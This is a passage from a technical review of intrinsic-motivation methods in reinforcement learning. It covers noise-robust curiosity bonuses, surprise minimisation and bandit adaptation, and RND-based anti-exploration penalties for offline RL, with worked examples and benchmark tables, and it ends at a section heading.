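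Hou and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions that include Gaussian noise, an idealised version of this bonus is at least a constant times the information gained about the model, and is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. Comparing against a single earlier model instead of an average would break this guarantee, because the bonus could turn negative while the agent was learning. Even with the average, the bonus could be large when the information gain is small, because the guarantee sets only a lower limit on the bonus.

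One test of LPM used a simulated car in a valley, with an extra action that froze the car and displayed random numbers. The table gives the share of the car's possible positions and speeds that agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error on action-related features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
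| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |

LPM lost the least coverage when noise was added. But it led ensemble disagreement by only six points, and its own results had a reported spread of ±14.6. Without noise, four of the six rival methods covered more than LPM.

Results were similar in a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. LPM agents reached the most places both when one wall displayed static (1,434) and when standing idle triggered a random image (1,340), but a method that rewards novelty within each episode did slightly better in the maze without noise. LPM also did best in four of six Atari games. Adding noise triggered by the agent's actions lowered LPM's Space Invaders score by 3.9%, while the score of the method that had done best in the game without noise fell to zero.

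Rewarding learning progress can also end exploration too early. Blad and colleagues note that a network's error sometimes stays flat for a long time, or even rises, before it suddenly falls. An agent rewarded for falling error would get no reward during the plateau and might leave just before the improvement. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* suggests that an agent needs no separate novelty bonus as long as its learning progress does not stagnate, but learning progress does stagnate during a plateau.

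### Subtracting an estimate of the noise

Another remedy keeps prediction error as the bonus but subtracts the part that comes from chance. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, use a network with two outputs. One predicts the next state, and the other predicts the variance $\hat\sigma^2$, meaning how far the outcome will typically scatter around that prediction. For a single number with squared error $e$, the network minimises

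$$\frac{e}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\log\hat\sigma^2$$

A high variance estimate makes the first term smaller, so the network can excuse a large error by declaring the outcome random. The second term makes that excuse costly. When the weight $\lambda$ is 1, the best estimate equals the average squared error. The curiosity bonus is then

$$r^i = e - \eta\,\hat\sigma^2,$$

averaged over all the numbers in the observation, where $\eta$ sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. For the television in the example, the error and the noise estimate both settle at 2.0. With $\eta = 1$ the bonus is zero. With $\eta = 2$, the value Mavor-Parker and colleagues used for two video games, it would be −2.0, which turns the correction into a penalty for noise.

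One test of this bonus used grid worlds with four and six rooms, where one otherwise useless action replaced about half of the next observation with random values. Agents with the bonus explored about as well as agents rewarded for plain prediction error when that action was unavailable. Adding the action made the prediction-error agents visit far fewer places but barely affected the agents with the new bonus. Another test gave agents in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders an extra action that displayed a random photograph. RND and curiosity based on action-related features did better than the new method in the original games, but worse once this action was added.

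Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found an agent trapped by randomness built into a game. In the Atari game Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car through a maze and robs banks, which move to random places whenever the car leaves and re-enters. An agent trained on curiosity alone kept leaving and re-entering while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also could not predict. This happened to raise its score, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered less of the maze. Subtracting the noise estimate made the agent cover more of the maze and score less, so the score was a misleading measure of exploration here.

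The method works only if the network can separate error caused by randomness from error that more learning would reduce. In the new room, where the error also starts at 2.0, the network might wrongly attribute all of it to chance, and the bonus would be zero when there was most to learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation isn't guaranteed, and that noise estimates can become unreliable in the unfamiliar territory an explorer is meant to visit.

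Hou and colleagues later tested the method against LPM, and it did poorly. In the car task, it covered 33.0% without noise and 13.2% with noise. In another test, images of the digit 0 always led to the same image, while images of 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The noise-subtracting bonus took about 400 training steps to reach zero for both kinds of image, compared with about 150 for LPM. Until then, the two kinds earned different bonuses, so an agent would have favoured the random one.

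### Rewarding a change in beliefs about the hidden state

In *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024) reward the agent when a new observation changes its beliefs about the situation, not when its prediction was wrong. They call this hidden-state curiosity.

Their model summarises the situation in a set of hidden variables $z_t$. Before looking, it uses its memory and the last action to form a probability distribution over them, $p(z_t)$. After looking, it forms a second distribution, $q(z_t)$, which also takes the new observation into account. The bonus is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

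$$r^i_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t)\,\|\,p(z_t)\big)$$

If the robot already expects static on the television, the exact pattern of dots need not change its beliefs about the room, so the bonus can be zero even when the robot predicts the dots wrongly. Training also tends to keep random detail out of the hidden variables, because the loss penalizes differences between the two distributions, with weight $\beta$.

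Tinker and colleagues tested this with a simulated duck in T-shaped mazes. The duck saw 8-by-8-pixel images and had 30 steps to find an exit. In one maze, a nearby exit always gave a reward of 1, while a farther one behind an obstacle gave 0 or 10 with equal probability. The researchers set traps by making walls near the worse exit change colour at random at every step. They trained 360 agents of each of six types, with and without traps. The types differed in their kind of curiosity and in whether they were also rewarded for varied actions.

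The traps made agents with prediction-error curiosity choose the better exit less often (significant at the 99% confidence level), and some just circled in front of the changing walls. Agents with hidden-state curiosity showed no such harm, here or in a series of progressively larger mazes.

The wall colours changed regardless of what the duck did, so the experiments cover state noise but not noise the agent can trigger, as with a television and a remote control. Tinker and colleagues found their settings by extensive trial and error, and report that it can be hard to balance $\beta$ against the weight of the bonus. If $\beta$ is too low, there is little pressure on the model to keep the colours out of its hidden variables, and the duck can be drawn to them again. If it is too high, the model may also leave out things worth learning.

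### Measuring change in the model's parameters

Blad and colleagues look at learning inside the network instead of in its predictions. After each observation, training computes a gradient, which indicates how each parameter should change to reduce the error. Random outcomes push a parameter up one time and down the next, while outcomes with a pattern keep pushing it the same way.

A running average of past gradients, called momentum, separates these cases. If the gradients for one parameter are +1, −1, +1 and −1, the average stays near zero. If they are all +1, it moves towards +1. Gradient-momentum coupling gives an observation $x$ a high score when its own gradient is large in parameters that have been moving steadily:

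$$r(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left|\frac{g_i\,\hat m_i}{s_i}\right|$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for parameter $i$, $\hat m_i$ is its momentum, and $d$ is the number of parameters. The scale $s_i$ keeps parameters that usually have large gradients from dominating the sum. Because of the absolute value, an observation also counts if its gradient opposes the current direction of learning.

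In the first tests, an agent chose which of four groups of images a classifier would train on. The share of random labels ranged from 0% to 75% across the groups. The score was the area under the classifier's error curve, scaled so that choosing groups at random gave 1.00. Lower scores were better. On colour photographs, prediction-error curiosity scored 1.23 because it kept choosing the noisiest group, while gradient-momentum coupling scored 0.99. On handwritten digits the scores were 1.13 and 1.00. Gradient-momentum coupling therefore avoided the harm from noisy labels, but it was hardly better than choosing at random. When all labels were learnable, prediction error did slightly better, scoring 0.92 against 0.96 on the digits.

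It was more useful in a navigation task. The agent had to cross up to six rooms, seeing only a small area in front of it. Whenever it turned, it saw something it could not have predicted from its last view, so turning had much the same effect as pressing a remote control. Agents rewarded for prediction error spent most of their steps in the six-room version turning, and did barely better than agents with no bonus. When Blad and colleagues kept the same networks and changed only how they calculated the bonus, the agents solved the task.

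Once the classifier had learned what it could, gradient-momentum coupling slightly favoured the noisy groups over the noise-free one, because only the noisy groups still produced sizeable gradients. The method also cannot distinguish useful learning from useless memorisation. Blad and colleagues did not run LPM on the navigation task, so it is unclear which of the two methods works better there.

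### Keeping the noise estimate for the warning

A slippery floor presents the same problem as a noisy television, but it can also hurt the robot. Where the robot will come to rest is partly random, so a robot rewarded for raw prediction error would be drawn to the floor, much as the agent in Montezuma's Revenge was drawn to the boundary between two rooms. The remedies aim to remove this attraction, but that would only make the robot indifferent to the floor and wouldn't teach it to be careful there.

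Suppose the robot often crosses a landing and stops, on average, 30 cm from the top of the stairs. The standard deviation of its stopping point is 10 cm on a dry floor and 20 cm on a wet one. If the variation follows a bell curve, the robot goes over the edge about once in 740 crossings on the dry floor and once in 15 on the wet one. After enough practice it has nothing more to learn about either floor, so its learning progress is zero on both. It also predicts the same average stopping distance, 30 cm, for both. Only its estimate of the spread shows that the wet floor is more dangerous.

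A designer who reuses the cleaned-up curiosity signal as an alarm throws that estimate away. It should go to the warning instead. The necessary number is already available in each of the four methods, though not always in time:

| Method | What to keep for the warning | Available before acting? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | Output of the error model | Yes |
| Aleatoric mapping agents | Estimated variance | Yes |
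| Hidden-state curiosity | Error in predicting the observation | No |
| Gradient-momentum coupling | The model's prediction error | No |

The first two depend only on the current observation and the action being considered, so the robot can compute them before it steps onto the floor. The other two show only afterwards that an outcome was hard to predict. To use them in advance, the designer would have to train another network to forecast them, as LPM does.

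The total amount of noise is still a poor warning, because a television may produce more of it than a wet floor. The warning should depend on which quantities are uncertain. The network of Mavor-Parker and colleagues estimates a separate variance for each number in the observation and averages them only to compute the bonus. For a warning, the designer should skip the averaging and monitor the variance of quantities such as the robot's position and speed. A model that predicts only pixels will need additional outputs for these.

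A noise estimate can still trigger a warning on the robot's hundredth crossing of the wet floor, because practice makes the estimate more accurate without driving it to zero. The novelty alarms discussed earlier, by contrast, stop giving warnings if their predictor keeps learning. The noise estimate may be badly wrong on the first crossing, so the robot still needs an alarm for unfamiliar places, such as one based on a frozen predictor.

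Noise estimates also miss fully predictable dangers, like the hot stove, and filtering noise out of the bonus does not help with them either. Hou and colleagues ran LPM in a grid world where curiosity can lead an agent into deadly lava, and the LPM agents succeeded about as often as agents with ordinary prediction-error curiosity.

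## Deciding when surprise is rewarded and when it is penalised

One way to keep a bonus and a penalty on surprise from cancelling out is to reward surprise in some situations and penalise it in others. Researchers have mostly studied this with agents that have no other reward, which makes it easy to see what agents can and cannot learn from surprise alone. Their work builds on research into agents that only avoid surprise.

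### Rewarding the familiar

In most video games used for curiosity research, little happens until the player acts. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, studied what they call unstable environments, where disruptive events keep happening whatever the agent does. In Tetris, for example, blocks pile up unless a skilled player clears them. Their agent's reward is

$$r(s_t) = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

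Here $p_\theta$ is a density model of the states the agent has visited so far in the episode. A state with probability 0.5 gives a reward of −0.7, and one with probability 0.01 gives −4.6, so the agent does best by returning to familiar states. The model changes at every step, so the same state can give different rewards at different times. To keep the learning problem well defined, the agent also receives the model's parameters and the step number as input.

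On a small Tetris board, the surprise-minimising agent learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing games, matching an agent trained directly to avoid losing. Agents rewarded for novelty built more and more varied patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse. In Doom, the surprise-minimising agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid trained to minimise surprise started sliding towards a cliff at one metre per second. It learned to brace itself and stop at the edge, while novelty-seeking humanoids jumped off.

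The humanoid avoided the cliff because falling bodies tumble into irregular poses, although its behaviour looks like caution. Berseth and colleagues found that the same reward could also favour dying. In Doom, the agent learned to end the episode as soon as possible because that took it back to a familiar starting state, so they had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agent could keep surprise low by quickly stacking pieces into a single tower and losing, so they made the episode continue after a lost game. Curious agents, by contrast, tend to avoid "game over".

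The method also has to suit the environment. Berseth and colleagues measured this using state entropy, which is high when an agent's states are varied. In Tetris, minimising surprise lowered the entropy by 11.9 compared with acting at random, while seeking novelty raised it by only 1.5. In the Atari game Berzerk, minimising surprise lowered it by only 2.9, while seeking novelty raised it by 17.2. They expected surprise minimisation to do poorly in most Atari games, which are more like Berzerk than Tetris.

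An agent can also be rewarded for novelty and penalised for surprise at the same time. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the surprise-minimising agent did not explore enough to find a safe room. When Berseth and colleagues added a bonus based on visit counts, the agent found the room, with more surprise early on but less later. The bonus and the penalty did not cancel out because they used different data. Novelty bonuses usually compare a state with all past experience, while the penalty compared it only with the current episode.

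### The dark-room problem

An agent can minimise surprise by standing still if nothing around it happens by itself. This is the dark-room problem, raised by critics of the theory that brains work to minimise surprise. They asked why, if the theory were right, animals don't find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) respond to these critics in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*.

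*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) built such a room for an artificial agent. Two policies take turns controlling the agent, one rewarded for finding surprise and the other for avoiding it. The agent starts in a noisy room with an open door to a dark one. The surprise-avoiding policy first learned to go into the dark room. It then learned to shut the door, which made it harder for the other policy to reach anything surprising.

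Defenders of the theory reply that surprise is always relative to a model, and that an animal's model includes expectations about its own body. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives an aversion to dehydration as one such expectation. On this view, most animals would be highly surprised to be shut in a dark room. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, add that some of these bodily expectations are innate and held with high confidence. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that minimising prediction error over the long term naturally leads to curious actions, which take an agent out of the dark room.

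The long-term argument gives a robot a reason to leave the room but not to avoid the stairs. Built-in expectations could make it avoid them, but someone would have to tell the robot which conditions to expect, which amounts to specifying harm separately. Berseth and colleagues did something similar when they started the density model of a simulated walker with eight recordings of walking, and the walker learned faster and fell less. A household robot could likewise start with recordings of safe rooms, but the protection would fade if the model kept learning, as with a novelty alarm.

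### Letting a bandit choose the direction

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent discover which direction suits its environment. They treat the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the payoff of the one it picked. The two options are to reward surprise or to penalise it:

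1. Before training, the researchers let an agent act at random and measure its average state entropy, $H_{\text{rand}}$.
2. At the start of each episode, the bandit picks a direction. It favours the one with the better average payoff so far, plus a bonus for a direction it has rarely tried.
3. The agent trains for one episode with that direction and ends with state entropy $H_m$.
4. The bandit receives the payoff

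$$f_m = \left|\frac{H_m - H_{\text{rand}}}{H_{\text{rand}}}\right|$$

Suppose the random agent's entropy is 10. If the agent ends with an entropy of 4 when it avoids surprise and 12 when it seeks surprise, the payoffs are 0.6 and 0.2, and the bandit learns to favour avoidance. The reasoning is that a random agent cannot control how varied its experience is, so an entropy far above or below the random agent's suggests control.

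The researchers tested this adaptive agent without any task reward and compared it with agents that always sought or always avoided surprise. In a still maze, the surprise-avoiding agent stayed in place, while the surprise-seeking and adaptive agents consistently found the goal. In Tetris, the adaptive agent settled on avoiding surprise and consistently survived for the full 200 steps.

The adaptive agent showed a weakness in Butterflies, a game in which it catches randomly moving insects and each catch makes the scene more predictable. On a 32-by-32 grid, it learned to avoid surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies. On a 10-by-10 grid, seeking and avoiding surprise changed the entropy by about the same amount, and the agent settled on seeking surprise, which meant avoiding the butterflies. When butterflies were densely packed on the large grid, a random agent already caught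 many of them, so the bandit got a larger reward for leaving them alone. At intermediate densities, it kept switching between seeking and avoiding surprise.

The team also tried MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. The bandit reliably picked the direction that changed entropy more. In Freeway, the agent scored about as well as one trained on the game's own reward, and the researchers report a similar result in Breakout. In Space Invaders and Seaquest, agents trained to score well had about the same entropy as random ones, so controlling entropy helped little.

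The payoff measures how much influence the agent has, not whether that influence does any good. The bandit also chooses between seeking and avoiding surprise only once per episode, so a household robot that passed both a new room and a stairwell in one episode would have to treat them the same way. Hugessen and colleagues suggest letting the choice change at any time as a possible extension.

### One formula for both directions

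In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) object that switching between rewarding and penalising surprise makes the reward non-stationary, meaning that it changes even when the environment does not. If the same surprise gives a reward of +2 in one episode and −2 in the next, estimates of future reward learned under one sign are wrong under the other.

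The objection is weaker than it sounds. Hugessen and colleagues include the chosen direction (rewarding or penalising surprise) in the agent's input, so the agent can learn separate estimates for each. The direction the bandit picks still changes from episode to episode.

Furutanpey and Dustdar's alternative, called PRIME, uses a single formula. It rewards the expected information gain $I$ about how the world works and subtracts a penalty for randomness that no learning can remove:

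$$U = I - \lambda H_{\text{irr}} = H_{\text{total}} - (1+\lambda)\,H_{\text{irr}}$$

Here $H_{\text{total}}$ is the entropy of the agent's prediction for the next state, $H_{\text{irr}}$ is the irreducible part, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The two forms are equal because the information gain is $H_{\text{total}} - H_{\text{irr}}$. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* shows that a reward for learning progress has the same expected value as this information gain if the model starts with the correct prior beliefs.

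The experiments used $\lambda = 0.5$. Suppose two places each have a total entropy of 1.5. In a new room, only 0.2 of this entropy is irreducible, so the score is $1.5 - 1.5 \times 0.2 = 1.2$. In front of a television showing static, 1.4 is irreducible, so the score is $1.5 - 1.5 \times 1.4 = -0.6$. The robot goes to the room and avoids the television, although it is equally uncertain about both.

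The score also falls as the robot learns, from 1.2 to −0.1 once it knows the room and only the irreducible 0.2 remains. The same formula therefore rewards surprise at first and penalises it later, without a bandit to switch the sign.

Furutanpey and Dustdar approximate both terms in their experiments. They had planned to estimate information gain from disagreement within an ensemble, but the members became so similar that their disagreement fell to about $10^{-7}$, so they used visit counts instead. The penalty for randomness depends on how much outcomes vary, and it does not apply if unfamiliar situations lie a few steps ahead. To limit non-stationarity, they keep everything that defines the reward fixed for 1,000 steps at a time, though the reward can still change between these windows.

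The experiments with PRIME used a 10-by-10 maze and a 10-by-10 version of Butterflies with six butterflies. Each method was run 15 times. The maze column gives the highest success rate over any 20 consecutive episodes, averaged across runs.

| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| Surprise minimisation | 2.71 | 0.01 |
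| Ensemble disagreement | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| Random network distillation | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 0.93 |

PRIME did reasonably well in both games with the same settings. But RND, which only seeks novelty, nearly matched it in Butterflies and beat it in the maze. PRIME's success rate in the maze also fell to 0.04 by the end of training. The researchers had expected a decline, because an agent that knows the whole maze has nothing left to gain from exploring it. They suggest keeping the version of the agent that performed best during training.

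The Butterflies result is also weak evidence for a reward that works in both directions. PRIME's visit counts included the number of butterflies left but not their positions. Each catch therefore put the agent in a less familiar situation, which Furutanpey and Dustdar say was the main source of novelty, so the agent caught butterflies because it was seeking novelty. They acknowledge that these games do not test active avoidance of noise, since the butterflies disappear as the agent catches them. They also did not compare PRIME with the bandit method they criticise.

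### Separate scores for curiosity and fear

Okada and Kurashige (2025), in *Realization of Efficient Exploration by Self-Generating Evaluation Considering Curiosity and Fear Indices*, start from an earlier method that treated every large prediction error as a danger. A robot using that method avoided anything it had not yet learned to predict, and so never learned to predict it. Their new method looks at two numbers, the current prediction error $D$ and the latest change $\Delta$ in its recent average. With the constants from their worked example, the curiosity index is

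$$C = \tfrac12 e^{-(|D|-1)^2/2} + \tfrac12 e^{-(|\Delta|-1)^2/2}$$

It reaches its maximum of 1.00 when the error and the change are both 1. It is 0.61 when both are zero, because there is probably nothing left to learn, and almost zero when both are 6, because the input is probably too hard to learn. Moderate surprise therefore attracts the robot more than either extreme.

A higher fear index means there is less to fear. The index is 1.00 when the error and the change in error are both zero, and 0.03 when the error is 6 and steady. When the error and the change are both 6 in size, the index is 0.00 if the error is growing and 0.25 if it is shrinking. The method averages the two indices, and a higher average makes a place more attractive.

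Psychologists have long described a similar preference for moderate stimulation in people. Yanagisawa and Honda (2025), in *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain*, offer a mathematical explanation. In a standard Gaussian model, the information gained from an observation keeps growing with the prediction error. They add a small constant probability for any observation, which lets the model treat extreme ones as noise, so information gain rises to a peak and then falls as the error grows. This gives a reason to ignore extreme surprises as uninformative, but not to treat them as harmful.

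Okada and Kurashige tested their method on a simulated robot with a vibration sensor, which had to cross a grid with areas of weak, medium and strong vibration. Each run had 800 trials of at most 100 actions, and the vibration pattern changed halfway through. The robot also received ordinary rewards and penalties, including −10 for hitting a wall. With the earlier method, the robot turned back whenever the vibration changed, so it used an average of 79,795 actions per run, close to the maximum of 80,000. With the new method, it used 20,070.

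Almost all of this improvement came from making moderate errors attractive. A simpler version that ignored changes in the error needed 20,206 actions, less than 1% more than the full version, although its results varied more between runs. The experiment measured only how quickly the robot reached the goal, not how well the fear index kept it out of danger.

The paper's two anonymous reviewers both objected that Okada and Kurashige had compared the method only with their own earlier work, and not with standard curiosity methods such as RND. One reviewer added that performance in a simple grid world is weak evidence of how the method would perform in more complex environments, and asked for tests that remove or change parts of the formulas. The other criticised the lack of published code. Okada and Kurashige replied that the additional experiments would not be ready in time and left the comparison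 with standard methods to future work.

### A roulette wheel and a cliff

None of these methods requires information about what is harmful, and two extreme cases show the consequences. One is a fair roulette wheel with 37 numbers, which is harmless but unpredictable. The other is a cliff, where the robot can predict the fall perfectly and then lies motionless at the bottom. In both cases, the robot has already learned all it can.

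The wheel's entropy is $\ln 37 \approx 3.6$, all of it irreducible. Each row of the table uses its method's own measure, so numbers can only be compared within a row. The bandit scores are based on a random agent with an entropy of 2.0 and on episodes spent entirely watching the wheel or lying at the bottom. The curiosity and fear scores use the constants from the worked example and a steady error of 6 for the wheel.

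| Method | Score | Roulette wheel | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise minimisation | Reward per step | −3.6 | approaches 0 |
| Surprise-adaptive bandit | Payoff to the bandit | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| PRIME | Target $U$ | −1.8 | 0 |
| Curiosity and fear | Average of the two indices | 0.17 | 0.80 |

Every method gives the dangerous cliff a better score than the harmless wheel. Under surprise minimisation, the fall lowers the robot's score because it is unfamiliar, but a robot stuck beside the wheel would eventually gain by going over the edge to somewhere less surprising. PRIME gives the robot no reason to avoid the cliff, since there is no randomness to penalise.

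The bandit's result depends on the random agent's entropy. If it were below about 1.8, the wheel would get the higher payoff and the bandit would favour seeking surprise. That would keep the robot at the wheel, but only because the wheel is random. A robot at the bottom of the cliff would get the same payoff as one sitting still on a carpet.

Adjusting the constants cannot fix this, just as no alarm threshold could separate the hot stove from the corridor. The robot needs a separate measure of harm, such as a penalty that it considers when planning. Okada and Kurashige's full method includes one, an index that falls when sensor readings become very large, because strong inputs can damage a robot. At the cliff, that index would respond to the impact, after the robot had fallen.

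## Learning from recorded data by subtracting the exploration bonus

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent trains on a fixed set of recordings, such as human demonstrations or other robots' runs, and never acts during training. This prevents accidents while it learns, but also prevents it from checking its guesses.

The trouble starts with how such agents learn the value of an action. The value $Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each recording supplies a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$, and training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards a target:

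$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The maximum covers every action $a'$ possible in the next state, including those missing from the recorded data. The network has to estimate the values of these actions without data, and the maximum picks out the estimates that are too high. An agent learning online would try an overrated action, get less reward than expected and lower its estimate. Offline, nothing corrects the estimate, and the error spreads to the values of the actions that lead to that state.

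### Turning the bonus into a penalty

An offline agent should avoid the unfamiliar actions that an exploration bonus would encourage. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) subtracted the bonus from the reward instead of adding it, an approach they called anti-exploration.

The obvious way to do this is to subtract the bonus $b(s,a)$ from the recorded reward, but that has almost no effect. The recorded action is familiar by definition, and the model behind the bonus has trained on it, so its bonus is close to zero. The overrated guess is in the other half of the target, so Rezaeifar and colleagues put the penalty there:

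$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(Q(s',a') - b(s',a')\big)$$

Suppose the recorded reward is 1 and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.9. In the next state, a familiar action has a value of 5 and a bonus of 0.2, and an unfamiliar action has a value of 8 and a bonus of 4.

| Bonus subtracted from | Familiar next action | Unfamiliar next action | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 8 | 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 |
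| The recorded reward | 5 | 8 | (1 − 0) + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 |
| The next action's value | 4.8 | 4 | 1 + 0.9 × 4.8 = 5.32 |

With the penalty on next actions, the familiar action scores highest. The target is 5.32, slightly below the 5.5 that the familiar action would give without any penalty.

The result depends on the weight of the penalty. At half the weight, the unfamiliar action still scores higher than the familiar one, 6 to 4.9, and the target is 6.4. The familiar action scores higher only if the weight is above about 0.79.

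Rezaeifar and colleagues show that subtracting the bonus from the reward and subtracting it from the value estimates would lead to the same behaviour if the agent could compute exact values for every action in every state. The two differ offline because training updates the values of recorded actions only. The choice also matters during exploration, because a bonus added to the reward cannot make an agent optimistic about an action it has never tried. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) creates that optimism by adding the bonus to the value estimates.

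Many methods train an ensemble of value networks towards one shared pessimistic target. *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) shows mathematically that this can reward uncertain actions, even though the formula subtracts uncertainty.

Like a novelty alarm, the penalty doesn't guard against familiar dangers. If the recordings include robots touching the hot stove, the household robot will avoid it only if burns lowered the recorded rewards.

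### The dispute over random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND), a natural choice for the penalty, measures novelty by how badly a trained network copies a fixed random one. Rezaeifar and colleagues tested it on recordings of a simulated two-legged walker. They compared the RND error on recorded actions with the error on random actions, actions shuffled between states, and recorded actions with added noise. The errors were so similar that the researchers judged RND too weak to serve as the penalty.

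They instead used an autoencoder, which reconstructs an action given the state. Its errors were mostly larger on the altered actions. They tested the resulting agent on D4RL, a collection of recorded runs on which random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The agent averaged 50.3 on locomotion and 42.6 on tasks with a simulated hand. CQL, a method that directly lowers the values of unrecorded actions, scored 52.3 and 40.3, so anti-exploration was competitive but not clearly better.

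*Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) repeated the RND comparison and got the opposite result. RND separated recorded from altered actions about as well as an ensemble of 25 value networks. Nikulin and colleagues found that the predictor in the earlier study's published code had two fewer layers than the random network it had to copy, and such a predictor may fail to copy its target even on familiar data. They could not confirm this explanation because the earlier paper did not list its final RND settings.

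RND still performed badly as a penalty in their first agent, so they looked for another cause. They removed the value estimates from training, so that the policy was trained almost entirely to find actions with a low penalty. It failed with most designs of the random network, and its actions could even move further from the recorded ones. The penalty distinguished unfamiliar actions from familiar ones but was a poor guide for moving the policy back towards the familiar ones.

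The usual design feeds the state and the action into the random network side by side. Nikulin and colleagues instead use the state to rescale and shift the signals inside the network as it processes the action, a technique called FiLM. This made the penalty fall smoothly towards the recorded actions from anywhere in the action space in a small test problem.

The finished agent, SAC-RND, averaged 85.2 on 18 locomotion datasets and 76.6 on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze. The best competing methods scored 73.6 and 63.0 without ensembles, and 85.7 and 83.6 with them. A million training updates took about 20 minutes, compared with about seven hours for an ensemble of 500 networks.

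These averages came from only four training runs per dataset. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) lists ten-run averages of 82.6 on locomotion and 60.9 on AntMaze for the same method, so the advantage in the mazes was much less certain than it seemed.

The penalty weights are another weakness. Nikulin and colleagues chose the best weight for each dataset, and on locomotion these weights ranged from 0.1 to 25. They found that satisfactory results required trying at least five candidate policies in the real environment, so a designer who chose offline learning to avoid risky trials would still have to run some.

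### Gaps that look familiar

Yang and colleagues found that plain RND errors are also a poor measure of how often each action occurs in the data. Their variant uses many fixed random networks and trains the predictor each time on the output of one picked at random. After $n$ examples, the best prediction is the average of the $n$ outputs picked, and its distance from the average output of all the networks gives an estimate of $n$. Their agent averaged 86.0 on locomotion and 76.0 on AntMaze over ten runs.

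*Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious failure. RND trained on points arranged in a ring had low error on the ring, as it should, but also in the empty middle. If all of a robot's recordings came from the floor around an open stairwell, RND might also rate the stairwell as familiar. Burda and colleagues had not found this problem in their experiment with handwritten digits.

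Jeong and colleagues explain the failure with a mathematical model of very wide networks. The RND error depends on both the predictor and the random network. The two usually share a design, so the random network mostly produces patterns that the predictor can easily extend to regions without data. Jeong and colleagues replace the random network with random cosine waves with an adjustable length scale. A shorter scale makes the values in those regions harder to predict.

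| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND, reported by Nikulin and colleagues | 85.2 | 76.6 | 4 |
| RND, listed by Yang and colleagues | 82.6 | 60.9 | 10 |
| Many random networks (Yang and colleagues) | 86.0 | 76.0 | 10 |
| Random waves (Jeong and colleagues) | 87.8 | 76.6 | 10 |

The wave version has the best locomotion average, but ReBRAC, which doesn't use RND, scored 76.9 on AntMaze. Jeong and colleagues also tuned the length scale and the penalty weight for each dataset. They later found that three candidate scales, calculated from typical distances in the data, were enough to roughly match the best tuned scale on all 17 datasets they checked.

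If the scale is too short, the noisy-TV problem returns, because two noisy views of the same place start to look unrelated. RND can work as an offline penalty, but good benchmark scores do not show that it will detect a particular gap in the recorded data.

### Imagined runs and other penalties

An offline agent can stretch its data by learning a model of the environment and practising inside it. This adds a danger, since the agent may learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration*, train a separate network that gives each action a familiarity score $M$ between 0 and 1. They use it in two ways:

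- They add $\log M$ to the value of the next action. This is a penalty, because the logarithm is zero for a fully familiar action and negative otherwise.
- They multiply the scores along each imagined run and stop the run when the product falls below a threshold, 0.95 for locomotion. If every step scores 0.99, the run stops at the sixth step.

Practising in the model raised locomotion scores by 21.5% on average. Removing the penalty while still cutting runs short lowered the total score by 12.5%, and the score on one hopping task fell from 104.0 to 68.1. But the penalty slightly lowered scores on two tasks with randomly collected data. Unlike Nikulin and colleagues, the researchers used the same settings for all locomotion tasks.

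More recent papers measure unfamiliarity in other ways. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Penalized Action Noise Injection* (2025) adds noise to recorded actions and lowers the value target for each altered action by its squared distance from the original, so it needs no novelty model. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates visit counts and applies a penalty that shrinks as the count grows.

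*From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) trains RND only on an expert's behaviour and penalises departures from it, which works even when the recordings contain no rewards.

### When the agent starts to act

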